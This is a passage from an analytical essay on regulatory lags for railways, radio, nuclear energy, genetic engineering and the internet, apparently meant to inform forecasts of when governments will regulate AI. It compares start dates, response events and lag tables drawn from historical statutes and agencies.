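Counting state law removes most of that gap. The American delay is 41 years if the count ends at the Illinois commission and 9 if it ends at Rhode Island's board, one year less than Britain's. There is a good argument for including the states. Early American lines were short, states chartered nearly all of them, and for decades anyone with a complaint would have turned to a state legislature. Kanazawa and Noll point out that many states had regulated rates and routes for three decades before 1887. The National Archives describes railways after the Civil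 War as "entirely unregulated", although the same account mentions the states' Granger laws a few sentences later.

The argument against dating regulation from the first state board is that a board in one small state did nothing for people elsewhere. In January 1886, 24 states and one territory had railway commissions, and five more states and territories relied on statutes without a commission. The Senate Select Committee found little or no regulation in force in the remaining 16, which included Pennsylvania and New Jersey. The lag in Pennsylvania was therefore at least 56 years. Measuring the time until the first state acted captures only the quickest of dozens of governments, and at least one of so many is likely to be quick.

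Even the 57-year wait for a national law is debatable. In 1873 Congress limited how long companies could keep livestock confined in transit without food, water and rest. Counting this law, which named railways, would shorten the wait to 43 years. But it also covered ships, so it is doubtful that Congress wrote it specifically for railways. Congress had required inspections of steamboat boilers in 1838, so the National Archives is wrong to call railways the first industry under federal regulation.

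The 47-year gap also applies to only one kind of response event. Britain passed a law requiring continuous brakes in 1889, and the United States did so four years later, in 1893. A forecaster asking when governments forced companies to install known safety equipment would conclude that the two countries were about equally slow.

| Response event | Where | Year | From Trevithick (1804) | From Stockton and Darlington (1825) | From public steam service (1830) |
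|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail Act | Britain | 1838 | 34 | 13 | 8 |
| State board | Rhode Island | 1839 | 35 | 14 | 9 |
| Railway Regulation Act, inspectors | Britain | 1840 | 36 | 15 | 10 |
| Cheap trains, profit limits | Britain | 1844 | 40 | 19 | 14 |
| Railroad and warehouse commission | Illinois | 1871 | 67 | 46 | 41 |
| Interstate Commerce Act and Commission | United States | 1887 | 83 | 62 | 57 |
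| Power to order brakes and signalling | Britain | 1889 | 85 | 64 | 59 |
| Safety Appliance Act | United States | 1893 | 89 | 68 | 63 |
| Hepburn Act | United States | 1906 | 102 | 81 | 76 |

Counting from the Liverpool line instead of from Trevithick shortens every lag by 26 years. The proportional change is much larger for short lags than for long ones. It cuts the British lag to the 1840 Act by almost three-quarters, but the lag to the Hepburn Act by only a quarter.

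### Radio before broadcasting

Guglielmo Marconi applied for a British patent on wireless telegraphy in June 1896 and demonstrated his equipment to the Post Office that summer. Early radio sent Morse code and was most valuable at sea, because ships under way could not be connected by cable.

Britain's Wireless Telegraphy Act of 1904 made it illegal to set up or operate a wireless station without a licence from the Postmaster General, the minister in charge of the Post Office. Experimenters had a right to a licence, subject to conditions. The Act came 8 years after Marconi applied for his patent.

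The lag would be shorter still if existing law counts. The Post Office had held a monopoly on sending telegrams within the country since 1869, and in 1880 a court ruled that the telegraph laws covered telephone calls, even though Parliament had not been thinking of telephones. By the same reasoning, the monopoly arguably covered some wireless messages from the day Marconi arrived, which would make the lag minus 27 years. But the monopoly did not cover ships beyond territorial waters, where most of the early business was.

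International rules came almost as quickly. Marconi's company had instructed its operators not to exchange ordinary messages with stations that used a rival's equipment. In November 1906, 27 countries signed a convention in Berlin that required coastal stations to exchange messages with ships whatever radio system the ships used. It took effect in July 1908. Counting from 1896, the agreement therefore took 10 years to be signed and 12 to take effect. The United States still had no radio statute of its own by then. Its delegates had signed the convention, but the Senate did not approve it until 1912.

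Congress passed its first radio law, the Wireless Ship Act, in June 1910, 14 years after Marconi's patent application. The act required ocean-going passenger steamers with 50 or more people aboard to carry a skilled operator and a working radio with a range of at least 100 miles, unless they were sailing between ports less than 200 miles apart. It counts as a first statute, although it did not regulate who could transmit.

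The Radio Act of August 1912, passed four months after the *Titanic* sank, was the first American law to control radio transmission in general. Stations and their operators needed licences from the Secretary of Commerce and Labor. The Act confined most private stations, including amateurs, to wavelengths of 200 metres or less, which experts then considered nearly useless. Its lag is 16 years, twice that of the similar British Act.

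### Why broadcasting has a negative lag

On 2 November 1920, Westinghouse's station KDKA in Pittsburgh broadcast the presidential election results, and went on to broadcast daily. Historians often take this as the start of regular broadcasting, though a Dutch engineer had begun a series of radio concerts a year earlier.

KDKA was always regulated, because Westinghouse had obtained a licence under the Radio Act of 1912, which covered broadcasting as a form of transmitting. The first American statute that applied to regular broadcasting therefore came 8 years before it began, a lag of minus 8 years. If the Wireless Ship Act counts as the first radio law, the lag is minus 10 years, but that Act placed no duties on a station in Pittsburgh.

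The Radio Act of 1912 suited broadcasting poorly. Congress had expected a limited number of stations, which would mostly send short messages and could take turns, but broadcasters transmitted for hours at a time and wanted their own wavelengths. Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, tried to keep order by assigning wavelengths and hours. In 1923 a federal appeals court ruled that he could not refuse a licence to a qualified applicant, although he could still choose the wavelength. Then Zenith, a radio manufacturer, moved its station near Chicago without permission to a wavelength that Hoover had left for Canada. In April 1926 a federal court found that the Act gave him no power to punish the company.

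The Attorney General agreed with the court that July, and Hoover stopped trying to control wavelengths. Almost 200 new stations went on the air before the following February, according to a 1943 Supreme Court opinion on broadcasting networks. Existing stations changed wavelength and raised their power as they liked, and in many places listeners heard several programmes at once. In November 1926 an Illinois state court protected the Chicago Tribune's station from a newcomer on a nearby wavelength because the Tribune had been there first. Like the Tennessee embryo case, this ruling would not appear in a count of statutes.

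Congress passed the Radio Act on 23 February 1927. It created the Federal Radio Commission, whose five members could refuse licences and assign wavelengths, power and hours according to the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". Congress gave the commission most of its powers for only one year, after which they were to return to the Secretary of Commerce. It then extended them several times, and made the arrangement indefinite at the end of 1929. The lag from regular broadcasting to a dedicated regulator is seven years, or about nine if counted to the end of 1929, when the regulator became a lasting one.

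The Communications Act of June 1934 replaced this body with the Federal Communications Commission, which also took over telephones and telegraphs. The Act is the usual choice for radio's comprehensive law, and it came 14 years after KDKA's first broadcast. That choice is debatable, because Congress copied most of the radio provisions from the Act of 1927. A forecaster who cares about what broadcasters had to do could use 1927 instead, which gives 7 years for both the regulator and the comprehensive law. The 14-year figure makes sense for a forecaster who cares about when a single permanent agency covered all electronic communication.

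| Response event | Where | Year | From Marconi (1896) | From regular broadcasting (1920) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wireless Telegraphy Act | Britain | 1904 | 8 | −16 |
| Berlin convention signed | International | 1906 | 10 | −14 |
| Wireless Ship Act | United States | 1910 | 14 | −10 |
| Radio Act | United States | 1912 | 16 | −8 |
| Radio Act and Federal Radio Commission | United States | 1927 | 31 | 7 |
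| Communications Act | United States | 1934 | 38 | 14 |

Britain passed its first radio statute before the United States did but created a dedicated regulator much later. The Post Office licensed a single broadcaster, the BBC, from 1922, and ministers saw little need for a separate body to supervise one company. The Independent Television Authority, created in 1954 to oversee commercial television, was the first British regulator of private broadcasters. Commercial radio had no equivalent until 1972. The government had controlled who could broadcast from the start, however, so it would be misleading to call Britain slow on the basis of these dates.

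### One technology or two?

The two columns of lags in the radio table come from the same six events. The correct column depends on whether broadcasting was a new technology in 1920 or a new use of an old one.

There are good reasons to treat ship radio and broadcasting as one technology. Both relied on the same physical effect and shared the same limited range of wavelengths, and interference was the central problem for regulators in both cases. Congress treated them as one in 1927, when it put both under the same commission. On this view, it took 31 years for radio to get a dedicated regulator.

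Wireless telegraphy and broadcasting, however, had little in common in how they were used. Wireless telegraphy linked trained operators exchanging private messages, and governments mainly worried about safety at sea, military secrecy and Marconi's dominance. Broadcasting sent speech and music to millions of untrained listeners and raised questions about advertising, political fairness and who should get to speak on air. Nobody in 1912 could have written good rules on those matters. If the aim is to learn how fast governments react to a problem once it exists, 7 years is the more informative figure and the 24 years before 1920 are irrelevant.

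Splitting radio into telegraphy and broadcasting keeps the 31-year lag for telegraphy, because the new commission also licensed ship and coastal stations, and adds a 7-year lag for broadcasting. Radio then counts twice in any median across technologies. A forecaster who splits technologies freely can make governments look as quick as they like.

One safeguard is to choose the rule for splitting before looking at the laws. Splitting wherever a government had to pass a new Act is a poor rule, because the regulatory response would then determine where the count begins. A change of equipment is a more neutral test, but it doesn't cleanly separate broadcasting from telegraphy, because the vacuum tubes that made good broadcasting possible also transformed telegraphy and came into use before 1920. A change in who uses the technology works better. It separates ships' operators from a mass audience,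 and a forecaster can apply it to other technologies without knowing their legal history.

The same rule would separate Trevithick's 1804 engine, which served an ironworks, from the 1830 Liverpool line, which served anyone who bought a ticket. The UK Parliament drew a similar boundary in 1840, when it limited its Act to lines that carried passengers by steam or other mechanical power. This excluded private colliery lines and horse-drawn railways. A forecaster who starts radio in 1920 should therefore start railways in 1830.

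Measured from those matched starting events, the United States took 57 years to create a dedicated national regulator for railways and 7 for broadcasting. The two waits are not independent, however. Broadcasting got its regulator quickly partly because Congress by 1927 had forty years' experience with the railway regulator, the Interstate Commerce Commission, which the National Archives describes as a model for many later agencies. Since 1910 that commission had also had authority over the rates of companies sending wireless messages between states.

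## How long did nuclear energy and genetic engineering take to be regulated?

How long nuclear energy and genetic engineering took to be regulated depends on which event counts as the response. Both have a reputation for fast control. Congress put nuclear energy under a government monopoly within a year of the bombing of Hiroshima, and The Scientist's *Reconsidering Asilomar* calls the response to the first gene-splicing experiments "remarkably swift". Other reasonable choices of event give a lag of 37 years for nuclear energy and, for genetic engineering in the United States, a lag of more than 50 years that is still growing.

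### When nuclear energy began

Chemists in Berlin found evidence in December 1938 that uranium atoms could split. On 2 December 1942 a team in Chicago started the first reactor, as part of the secret American project to build an atomic bomb. The United States tested a bomb in July 1945 and dropped two on Japan that August. The first full-scale nuclear power station in the United States, at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, began supplying electricity in December 1957.

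The time it took to regulate nuclear energy can be counted from 1938, when scientists discovered fission, or from 1945, when the public and most of Congress learned that the technology worked. If the count starts at first use by the wider public, as it does for railways and broadcasting, it starts in 1957, when ordinary customers first received power from the Shippingport nuclear plant.

### The 1946 Act: monopoly and secrecy

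The US *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* became law on 1 August that year. It created a five-member Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and gave the commission ownership of all fissionable material, the uranium and plutonium that can release energy in a chain reaction. Nobody else could own a plant that produced such material, except for research facilities too small to supply a bomb. Selling or transferring more than a trivial amount of mined uranium required a licence.

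The Act also imposed secrecy rules, which covered the use of fissionable material to generate power as well as the design of weapons. Anyone who disclosed such data with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty if a jury recommended it.

Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, conclude that the law did not allow private commercial use of nuclear energy. The AEC could license civilian uses once it had reported on their likely effects and Congress had been in session for ninety days. But no ordinary licence could cover an activity that produced fissionable material, and a uranium-fuelled reactor normally makes plutonium as it runs.

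The 1946 Act clearly counts as a first statute. It also covered safety, since it required the AEC to take material back from users who ignored its safety standards. The Act came 8 years after the discovery of fission, 4 years after the first reactor and 1 year after the bomb.

However, these short lags measure how quickly a government shut other people out of a technology it already owned. Officials did not have to notice an industry, investigate it and overcome its lobbyists, as they did with railways. The most dangerous plants belonged to the AEC, whose employees inspected the contractors running them. A forecaster who wants to know how soon governments restrain private companies therefore learns little from 1946. Röhrlich notes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that state ownership is a common objection to comparing nuclear technology with AI.

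### The 1954 Act: permission to build

Congress replaced the law in 1954, mainly for foreign policy reasons. Walker and Wellock found that officials saw no urgent need for nuclear electricity but feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would develop it first. The new Act let private companies build and run reactors and gave them access to technical data. It also required the AEC to write rules protecting the public from radiation.

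A company now needed two approvals. The AEC would issue a construction permit if the safety analysis gave "reasonable assurance" that the plant could operate without undue risk, even if some technical questions remained open. Once the company had built the plant and shown that it met the safety requirements, the AEC would license the company to load fuel and start up. The AEC's radiation rules took effect in 1957, so a forecaster who dates regulation from when rules took effect would place it three years after the Act.

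Measured from Shippingport, the lag to the 1954 Act is minus 3 years. Private nuclear power could not have come before that Act, because the 1946 Act prohibited it, so the negative lag does not necessarily show foresight. In the terms of Gwern's 2013 notes, the eight years between the two Acts were a regulatory delay, when a technology waits for permission, rather than a lag. The practical effect of that delay is uncertain. Even after 1954, most electricity companies held back because of the expense and the risk of accidents, and the AEC was rather surprised that five individual companies or groups had announced plans for plants by August 1955.

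Shippingport is also an awkward starting point for private industry, because the government owned its reactor. Starting instead with Dresden, a large privately financed station in Illinois that entered service in 1960, would change the lag to minus 6 years.

### Why one agency promoted and policed the industry

The 1954 Act left the AEC responsible for making weapons, encouraging commercial nuclear power and protecting people from its hazards. Combining the last two made some sense when few people outside the programme understood reactors. After a dispute in 1956, the staff of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC for Congress, considered giving those two jobs to separate agencies. They advised against it, mainly because it would be hard to recruit qualified people for purely regulatory work.

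That dispute concerned a fast breeder reactor, which produces more fuel than it consumes. A group of electricity companies wanted to build one within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's outside safety advisers reported that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. While the application was under review, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress that he planned to attend the groundbreaking. The commissioners approved construction by three to one on 2 August 1956, on condition that the companies resolve the safety questions before the reactor started up.

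Congress responded in 1957 by requiring the AEC to publish its advisers' reports and hold a public hearing on every reactor application. It attached these safety reforms to a law that subsidised the industry by giving reactor owners $500 million of government accident cover, on top of the $60 million available from private insurers. The AEC disliked the reforms but accepted them because it wanted the insurance.

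Walker and Wellock, who wrote their history for the present nuclear regulator, judge that the AEC wrote careful rules and did not neglect safety, but considered the growth of the industry more urgent. Their account supports dating civilian safety regulation from 1954, but it also explains why many people would date it from the creation of an independent regulator.

### The 1974 Act and an independent regulator

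By the late 1960s, critics were complaining about the AEC's divided loyalties and about risks it did not regulate. Power stations discharged warm water that could harm fish, but the AEC said the 1954 Act let it regulate only radiation, and the courts agreed. Congress later gave it authority over these discharges, and in July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC had interpreted its duties under a new environmental law too narrowly. A forecaster looking for a comprehensive law might therefore count to about 1971 instead of 1954, which gives a lag of 14 years after Shippingport opened.

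Congress did not split the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and create an independent safety regulator until 1974. Critics had objected that the AEC regulated the same industry it promoted, but the immediate push came from the energy crisis that followed the Arab oil embargo. President Nixon asked for an agency that could concentrate on licensing nuclear plants, and presumably license them faster.

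President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began work on 19 January 1975, according to *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025). A separate agency took over research and development. The NRC began work 37 years after the discovery of fission, 33 years after the first reactor and 18 years after the Shippingport plant.

The wait for a dedicated nuclear regulator was arguably shorter than 37 years. Walker and Wellock point out that the NRC took over licensing and rule-making that AEC staff had done for two decades. The main change was that officials responsible for promoting nuclear power could no longer overrule safety decisions. The NRC (2014) credits this separation of regulator from promoter with "ensuring credible oversight". The 37-year figure is best described as the wait for an independent regulator, like the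 35-year figure for aviation.

A regulator's independence can also weaken later, which a lag ending in 1975 does not capture. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations within 18 months, and in June he dismissed one of its commissioners, the first time a president had done so, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The transformation of the NRC*. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026), a Washington policy group, describes the rewrite as an effort to make licensing faster and more consistent.

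### International control

President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in December 1953, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was founded in 1957. Röhrlich, a historian of the agency, stresses that this was more than a decade after the end of the war. Eisenhower presented his plan as a way both to share civilian technology and to limit the spread of weapons, so international policy, like American policy, combined promotion with control.

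The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968, 23 years after the first bombs. Non-nuclear states that joined promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. Gwern saw no meaningful global control of these weapons, but *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) is more favourable. President Kennedy had predicted that as many as 25 countries might have the weapons by the 1970s, but Vermeer counts only ten that ever acquired them, including one that gave them up. No country has used them in war since 1945.

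Gwern and Vermeer could agree on these facts and still record different lags. If the response event is a treaty that most countries accept, the lag from the bomb is 23 years. If it is enforceable limits on every nuclear-armed state, the lag is already more than 81 years. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty.

| Response event | Where | Year | From fission (1938) | From first reactor (1942) | From the bomb (1945) | From Shippingport (1957) |
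|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act, state monopoly | United States | 1946 | 8 | 4 | 1 | −11 |
| Atomic Energy Act, civil licensing | United States | 1954 | 16 | 12 | 9 | −3 |
| International Atomic Energy Agency | International | 1957 | 19 | 15 | 12 | 0 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | International | 1968 | 30 | 26 | 23 | 11 |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission begins work | United States | 1975 | 37 | 33 | 30 | 18 |

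### Genetic engineering: scientists acted first

In genetic engineering, the first objection came before the first successful experiment. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how Janet Mertz, a Stanford graduate student, planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in animals into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. When she mentioned this at a summer course in June 1971, her instructor was alarmed and telephoned her supervisor, Paul Berg, and Mertz dropped the experiment.

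Berg's laboratory published the first recombinant DNA, made by joining DNA from different organisms, in 1972. In 1973 other researchers, including one of Berg's students, got bacteria to copy foreign genes, including genes from a frog. The better starting date for the technology as people came to use it is 1973, because bacteria that copy foreign genes can also make useful proteins. Counting from 1972 instead would lengthen the lag before regulation by only one year.

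In July 1974 Berg and other leading biologists asked colleagues to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or attach DNA from animal viruses to the small rings of DNA that carry genes into bacteria. About 140 people then met at Asilomar, in California, from 24 to 27 February 1975. They agreed that most work could resume, with precautions matched to its estimated risk. The organisers kept the genetic engineering of humans and military uses off the agenda.

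The fast response that The Scientist praises was therefore mostly the work of scientists. Their voluntary pause came about a year after the experiments of 1973, but it doesn't end the regulatory lag because it wasn't a government act. In 1934, a committee of professional societies and equipment makers recommended a daily limit on radiation exposure to protect people working with X-rays and radium. If voluntary restraint counted, nuclear energy would therefore have a lag of minus 4 years from the discovery of fission.

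### Does a condition on funding count as regulation?

The first substantial government response came from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of the research. On 23 June 1976, it announced guidelines that applied from that day to its own laboratories and to those it funded (NIH, 1976). Vermeer dates the guidelines to 1975, which makes the lag from 1973 two years instead of the correct three.

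The NIH guidelines prohibited some experiments and sorted the rest into four levels of containment, ranging from ordinary precautions to airlocks, special ventilation and protective clothing. Scientists who broke the rules could lose NIH funding but committed no offence. NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, preferred guidelines to regulations because they were easier to revise as knowledge improved, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. NIH relaxed the guidelines in January 1979, after experiments with *E. coli* had caused no harm.

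Sources disagree about which laboratories had to follow the guidelines. The National Library of Medicine reports that federal agencies compelled the few private laboratories in the field to follow them. But the Congressional Research Service (1982) described the original version as binding only on research that NIH supported, with other federal funders adopting it later. *Council Extends Regulations on DNA*, a 1981 Harvard Crimson article, reports that officials at the biotechnology firm Biogen said they would be happy to abide by the guidelines, which suggests that the law did not already require companies to do so.

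There is good evidence that the guidelines changed what researchers did. Cloning natural human genes required the strictest containment, so Herbert Boyer, a co-founder of the biotechnology company Genentech, arranged in February 1977 to use artificial genes, which avoided the restrictions. One of the chemists he hired later confirmed that the controversy had influenced the plan. But compliance was uneven. An observer in Boyer's laboratory reported that it seemed "almost chic not to know the NIH rules". In early 1977 a researcher in San Francisco cloned rat insulin genes using a DNA carrier that NIH had not yet certified. His colleagues discovered the breach but kept working with the clones for a time before destroying them.

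A forecaster who counts funding conditions as regulation has to look for them in every case. The 1946 Act, for example, required the AEC to put health and safety terms in its research contracts. Under this definition, a technology that begins with public money can hardly have a long lag, because even the first grant can carry conditions, whereas a privately financed technology can't be regulated this way.

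NIH was in much the same position as the AEC. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected that an agency could not properly regulate research it paid for, but NIH kept both roles and Congress never created a separate regulator. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* records that NIH had an advisory committee on recombinant DNA from 1974, but the committee only gave advice, so it is a weak candidate for a dedicated regulator.

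### The law that Congress did not pass

Between 1976 and 1979, members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills to regulate recombinant DNA, and none became law. The National Library of Medicine attributes this to divisions between members who supported strong penalties and those who trusted scientists or preferred to leave regulation to local governments.

*Innovation in biosafety oversight* adds that the bills failed partly because the guidelines had worked. *Pathogen Security* similarly argues that scientists avoided restrictive legislation by acting first. If so, the quick arrival of the guidelines is part of the reason the United States has gone so long without a statute. Statisticians would call the guidelines a competing event, meaning an outcome that makes the event being counted less likely or impossible. It would then be misleading to enter the United States as an ordinary censored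 case, as if its law were merely late.

Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, did pass a law. A citizens' board heard 75 hours of testimony and unanimously concluded that recombinant DNA research could proceed under rules slightly stricter than NIH's, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. On 7 February 1977 the city council voted 9–0 for its *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977), which applied to every laboratory in the city, whoever paid for the work. It banned the most hazardous experiments, and violators faced fines of $200 a day and possible closure.

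The Cambridge ordinance turned a funding condition into an enforceable law within 4 years of 1973. It doesn't count as a first statute because that has to be national, but it bound scientists in Cambridge more tightly than anything Congress had done. The City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Ordinance* (2022) keeps the last NIH guidelines in force locally even if NIH abolishes them.

### What if the government reuses old laws?

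In October 1982 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved human insulin made by genetically engineered bacteria, the first medicine of its kind, under a drug law dating from 1938. A first approved product is an odd starting point for measuring how long regulation took, because a regulator must already have authority over a product to approve it.

The White House extended this approach to the rest of the industry four years later. The Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology*, published on 26 June 1986, assigned products to agencies by use. The FDA would deal with food and medicines, the Department of Agriculture with plants, and the Environmental Protection Agency with microbes used as pesticides, among other things. Howland summarises the policy in *Regulation for the Deliberate Release of Biotechnology Products* as a judgement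 that existing laws were adequate.

The framework announced how agencies would interpret their existing powers and created no new ones. The White House (1986) called it "a comprehensive regulatory policy", and counting it as regulation would give a lag of 13 years from 1973. Companies had wanted to know which laws applied to them. The Christian Science Monitor's *Biotech companies 'flash a thumbs-up' on US guidelines* reported that the industry welcomed the plan, although it relied on statutes passed when legislators had barely heard of biotechnology.

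A forecaster who accepts reused law has to decide which date to enter:

- The drug law of 1938 gives a lag of minus 35 years from 1973.
- The framework of 1986 gives 13 years.
- New rules under the old statutes give 14 years for the Department of Agriculture's rule on plants, issued in 1987, and 24 for the Environmental Protection Agency's rule on microbes, issued in 1997.

The dates of the new rules are probably the most useful to a company that wants to know when it will face new duties. The 1938 date is defensible for medicines, because the drug law required insulin's makers to prove it was safe and effective before selling it. That date would be misleading for genetic engineering as a whole, since the drug law did not cover engineered crops.

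Old laws can also fail to cover a product because of how it was made. The 1987 plant rule applied to organisms that might be plant pests, usually because developers had used DNA from one. In April 2016, when the original framework had nominally covered the technology for 30 years, the Department of Agriculture told the creator of a gene-edited mushroom that the rule did not apply because the mushroom contained no plant-pest DNA.

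Some observers doubted that the United States needed a new law on genetic engineering. In 1989 ACUS, a federal body that advises on how agencies work, found no sign that better coordination required new legislation. The absence of a comprehensive American law counts as a lag of more than 53 years only if that finding was wrong.

### Europe's directives and the American labelling law

The European Community, the forerunner of the EU, chose to write new law. In April 1990 it adopted one directive on work with engineered microbes in closed facilities and another requiring official consent to release engineered organisms into the environment. The lag from 1973 is 17 years. Individual countries had acted sooner. Since 1978, Britain had required laboratories to notify the authorities of genetic engineering work, whether or not they received public money. A forecaster comparing Europe with the United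 States could thus get 5 years for Britain against 3 for the United States, or 17 years for the Community against a US lag that has not ended.

The usual candidate for the first American statute on genetic engineering is the labelling law of July 2016, which gives a lag of 43 years. It requires food companies to disclose bioengineered ingredients, but it doesn't regulate safety, and labelling became mandatory only in 2022. A lag of 42 years is also defensible, because a spending law of December 2015 barred the FDA from reviewing trials that would make heritable changes to human embryos. Neither law would count if the test were whether Congress had settled the questions that Asilomar raised.

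A forecaster concerned with weapons would record a much shorter wait, 2 years from 1973. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) points out that the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans biological weapons however they are made, took effect on 26 March 1975, a month after Asilomar. Governments had opened the treaty for signature in 1972, before anyone had cloned a frog gene.

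| Response event | Where | Year | From first recombinant DNA (1972) | From first gene cloning (1973) | From approved insulin (1982) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH guidelines | United States | 1976 | 4 | 3 | −6 |
| City ordinance | Cambridge, Massachusetts | 1977 | 5 | 4 | −5 |
| Coordinated Framework | United States | 1986 | 14 | 13 | 4 |
| Directives on genetic engineering | European Community | 1990 | 18 | 17 | 8 |
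| Labelling law | United States | 2016 | 44 | 43 | 34 |
| Comprehensive law | United States | none by December 2026 | more than 54 | more than 53 | more than 44 |

These lags don't measure whether people obeyed the rules. By 2013 researchers had developed CRISPR-Cas9, a far more precise tool for editing genes. Chinese regulations already ruled out using it to create babies, so the lag for that use was negative. In 2018 a Chinese scientist nevertheless announced the birth of the first children with edited genomes, and a court later sentenced him to three years in prison. Vermeer considers this a failure of governance.

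### Which of the two was fast?

If the response event is the first national statute, nuclear energy and genetic engineering are at opposite extremes. Congress passed a nuclear law 4 years after the first reactor, but did not pass a labelling law for genetic engineering until 43 years after the first gene cloning. The gap widens if we count from the general public's first use of each technology, which came 11 years after the nuclear law but 34 years before the labelling law. A forecaster who classed both technologies as quickly regulated would have to use a different response event for each.

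Some form of federal control came 4 years after the first working demonstration of nuclear energy, counting from the 1942 reactor, and 3 years after that of genetic engineering, counting from the 1973 cloning experiments. The most likely reason for both short lags is that the federal government was already funding the work. It owned the reactors and financed most of the early gene-splicing research, so it could set terms without first overcoming opposition from an established industry. The lags are therefore weak evidence about technologies that companies finance themselves, as they do most frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time).

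## Has the internet been regulated yet?

The American government paid for the early internet, as it had for the first reactors and much of the early gene-splicing research. It then handed the network to private companies and mostly left them alone. Some would say Congress regulated the internet in 1996. Others agree with a commenter on *Regulatory lags for New Technology*, who wrote that the process of bringing it under control "still continues and is not completed". The lag could therefore be 1 year, or more than 57 years so far.

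### Four possible starting dates

On 29 October 1969 researchers in Los Angeles sent the first message over the ARPANET, a network of research computers funded by the US Defense Department. On 1 January 1983 its operators switched to TCP/IP, a set of shared rules that lets separately designed networks exchange data. The internet is a network of networks, so 1983 is a common choice for its starting date. Vermeer suggests 1974, when two engineers published the details of TCP/IP.

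The general public came online later. In August 1991 Tim Berners-Lee, a computer scientist at the European physics laboratory CERN, invited outsiders to try the World Wide Web, a system of linked pages. On 30 April 1995 the National Science Foundation (NSF) shut down its backbone, the publicly funded network that had carried much of America's long-distance internet traffic. Vermeer stresses that the shutdown was deliberate. The NSF had told its regional networks to look for commercial customers and had encouraged companies to build long-distance networks.

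The year 1995 is the closest match for 1830 in railways and 1920 in broadcasting, although companies had been selling home connections since about 1990. Before 1995, the NSF's terms of use restricted commercial traffic on the backbone. A forecaster who counts the NIH's funding conditions as regulation has to count these terms too, which would make the lag from 1995 negative.

### The first American laws

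Congress passed the Communications Decency Act as part of a telecommunications law, which the president signed on 8 February 1996. The Act made it a crime to knowingly send "indecent" material to anyone under 18, or to display "patently offensive" material where they could see it. Offenders faced up to two years in prison.

On 26 June 1997, in *Reno v. ACLU*, the Supreme Court struck down both these bans and kept only the one on obscene material, which the constitutional right to free speech does not protect. The government had relied partly on earlier rulings about broadcasting. The court replied that broadcasting had a long history of regulation, used scarce frequencies and intruded into people's homes, and that none of this was true of the internet. In effect, the judges excluded broadcasting from the internet's reference class.

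A forecaster who had recorded a 1-year lag in 1996 would have had to decide in 1997 whether the internet still counted as regulated. The Act had lost much of its force, but parts of it survived. The most important was Section 230, which protects online services from being sued over what their users post.

Congress tried again in October 1998, with two children's laws in one large spending bill. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act required websites to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from children under 13. The other law set penalties of up to $50,000 in fines and six months in prison for operators of commercial websites who let minors see harmful material. Courts blocked it before it took effect, and it was never enforced. The official U.S. Code still prints it directly after Section 230, so someone using the code to measure how long regulation took could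 easily count it.

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act followed a week later. It banned tools for breaking copy protection. It also shielded online services from paying damages when users infringed copyright, if the services removed the material after a complaint.

### Does a law that protects an industry count?

Section 230 was a response to a 1995 ruling by a New York court that Prodigy, an online service, could be sued for defamation over an anonymous user's post. The court reasoned that Prodigy was a publisher, like a newspaper, because it had moderated its message boards. Another court had dismissed a similar claim in 1991 against CompuServe, which did not check what appeared on its service, so a company was safer if it removed nothing.

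Congress reversed this with Section 230. Its official text, the U.S. Code's *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, bars treating an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of what someone else posts. It also protects services from liability for removing, in good faith, material they consider objectionable. These protections do not cover federal crimes or copyright.

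Section 230 counts as a first statute because it is a binding national law written for the internet, though it seems odd to call it regulation when its stated policy is to keep the internet's free market "unfettered by Federal or State regulation". It also determines who bears a loss, because a person defamed on a website can sue the writer but usually not the site. It overrides conflicting state laws, which makes it a competing event, like the NIH guidelines, because it closed off some of the ways states might have regulated the internet themselves.

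One test of whether the internet has been regulated is whether a law gave online companies a new duty. Section 230 did not when it passed in 1996. In 1998 Congress added a small duty to tell new customers that parental-control products exist. The children's privacy law, passed the same day, imposed a larger one. Counting from 1995, this test lengthens the American lag only from 1 year to 3.

The lag is far longer if it is measured to when Congress made platforms responsible for their users' posts. In April 2018, 23 years after 1995, Congress removed part of platforms' legal shield in cases involving sex trafficking. In May 2025, 30 years after 1995, the Take It Down Act required platforms to remove nonconsensual intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request.

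Repealing a law that protects companies would make the count of internet statutes even more misleading. Techdirt's *Joseph Gordon-Levitt Goes To Washington DC, Gets Section 230 Completely Backwards* (2026) describes an event that Senator Dick Durbin held to call for Section 230 to expire. If it expired, online companies would face more lawsuits, but the number of internet statutes would fall.

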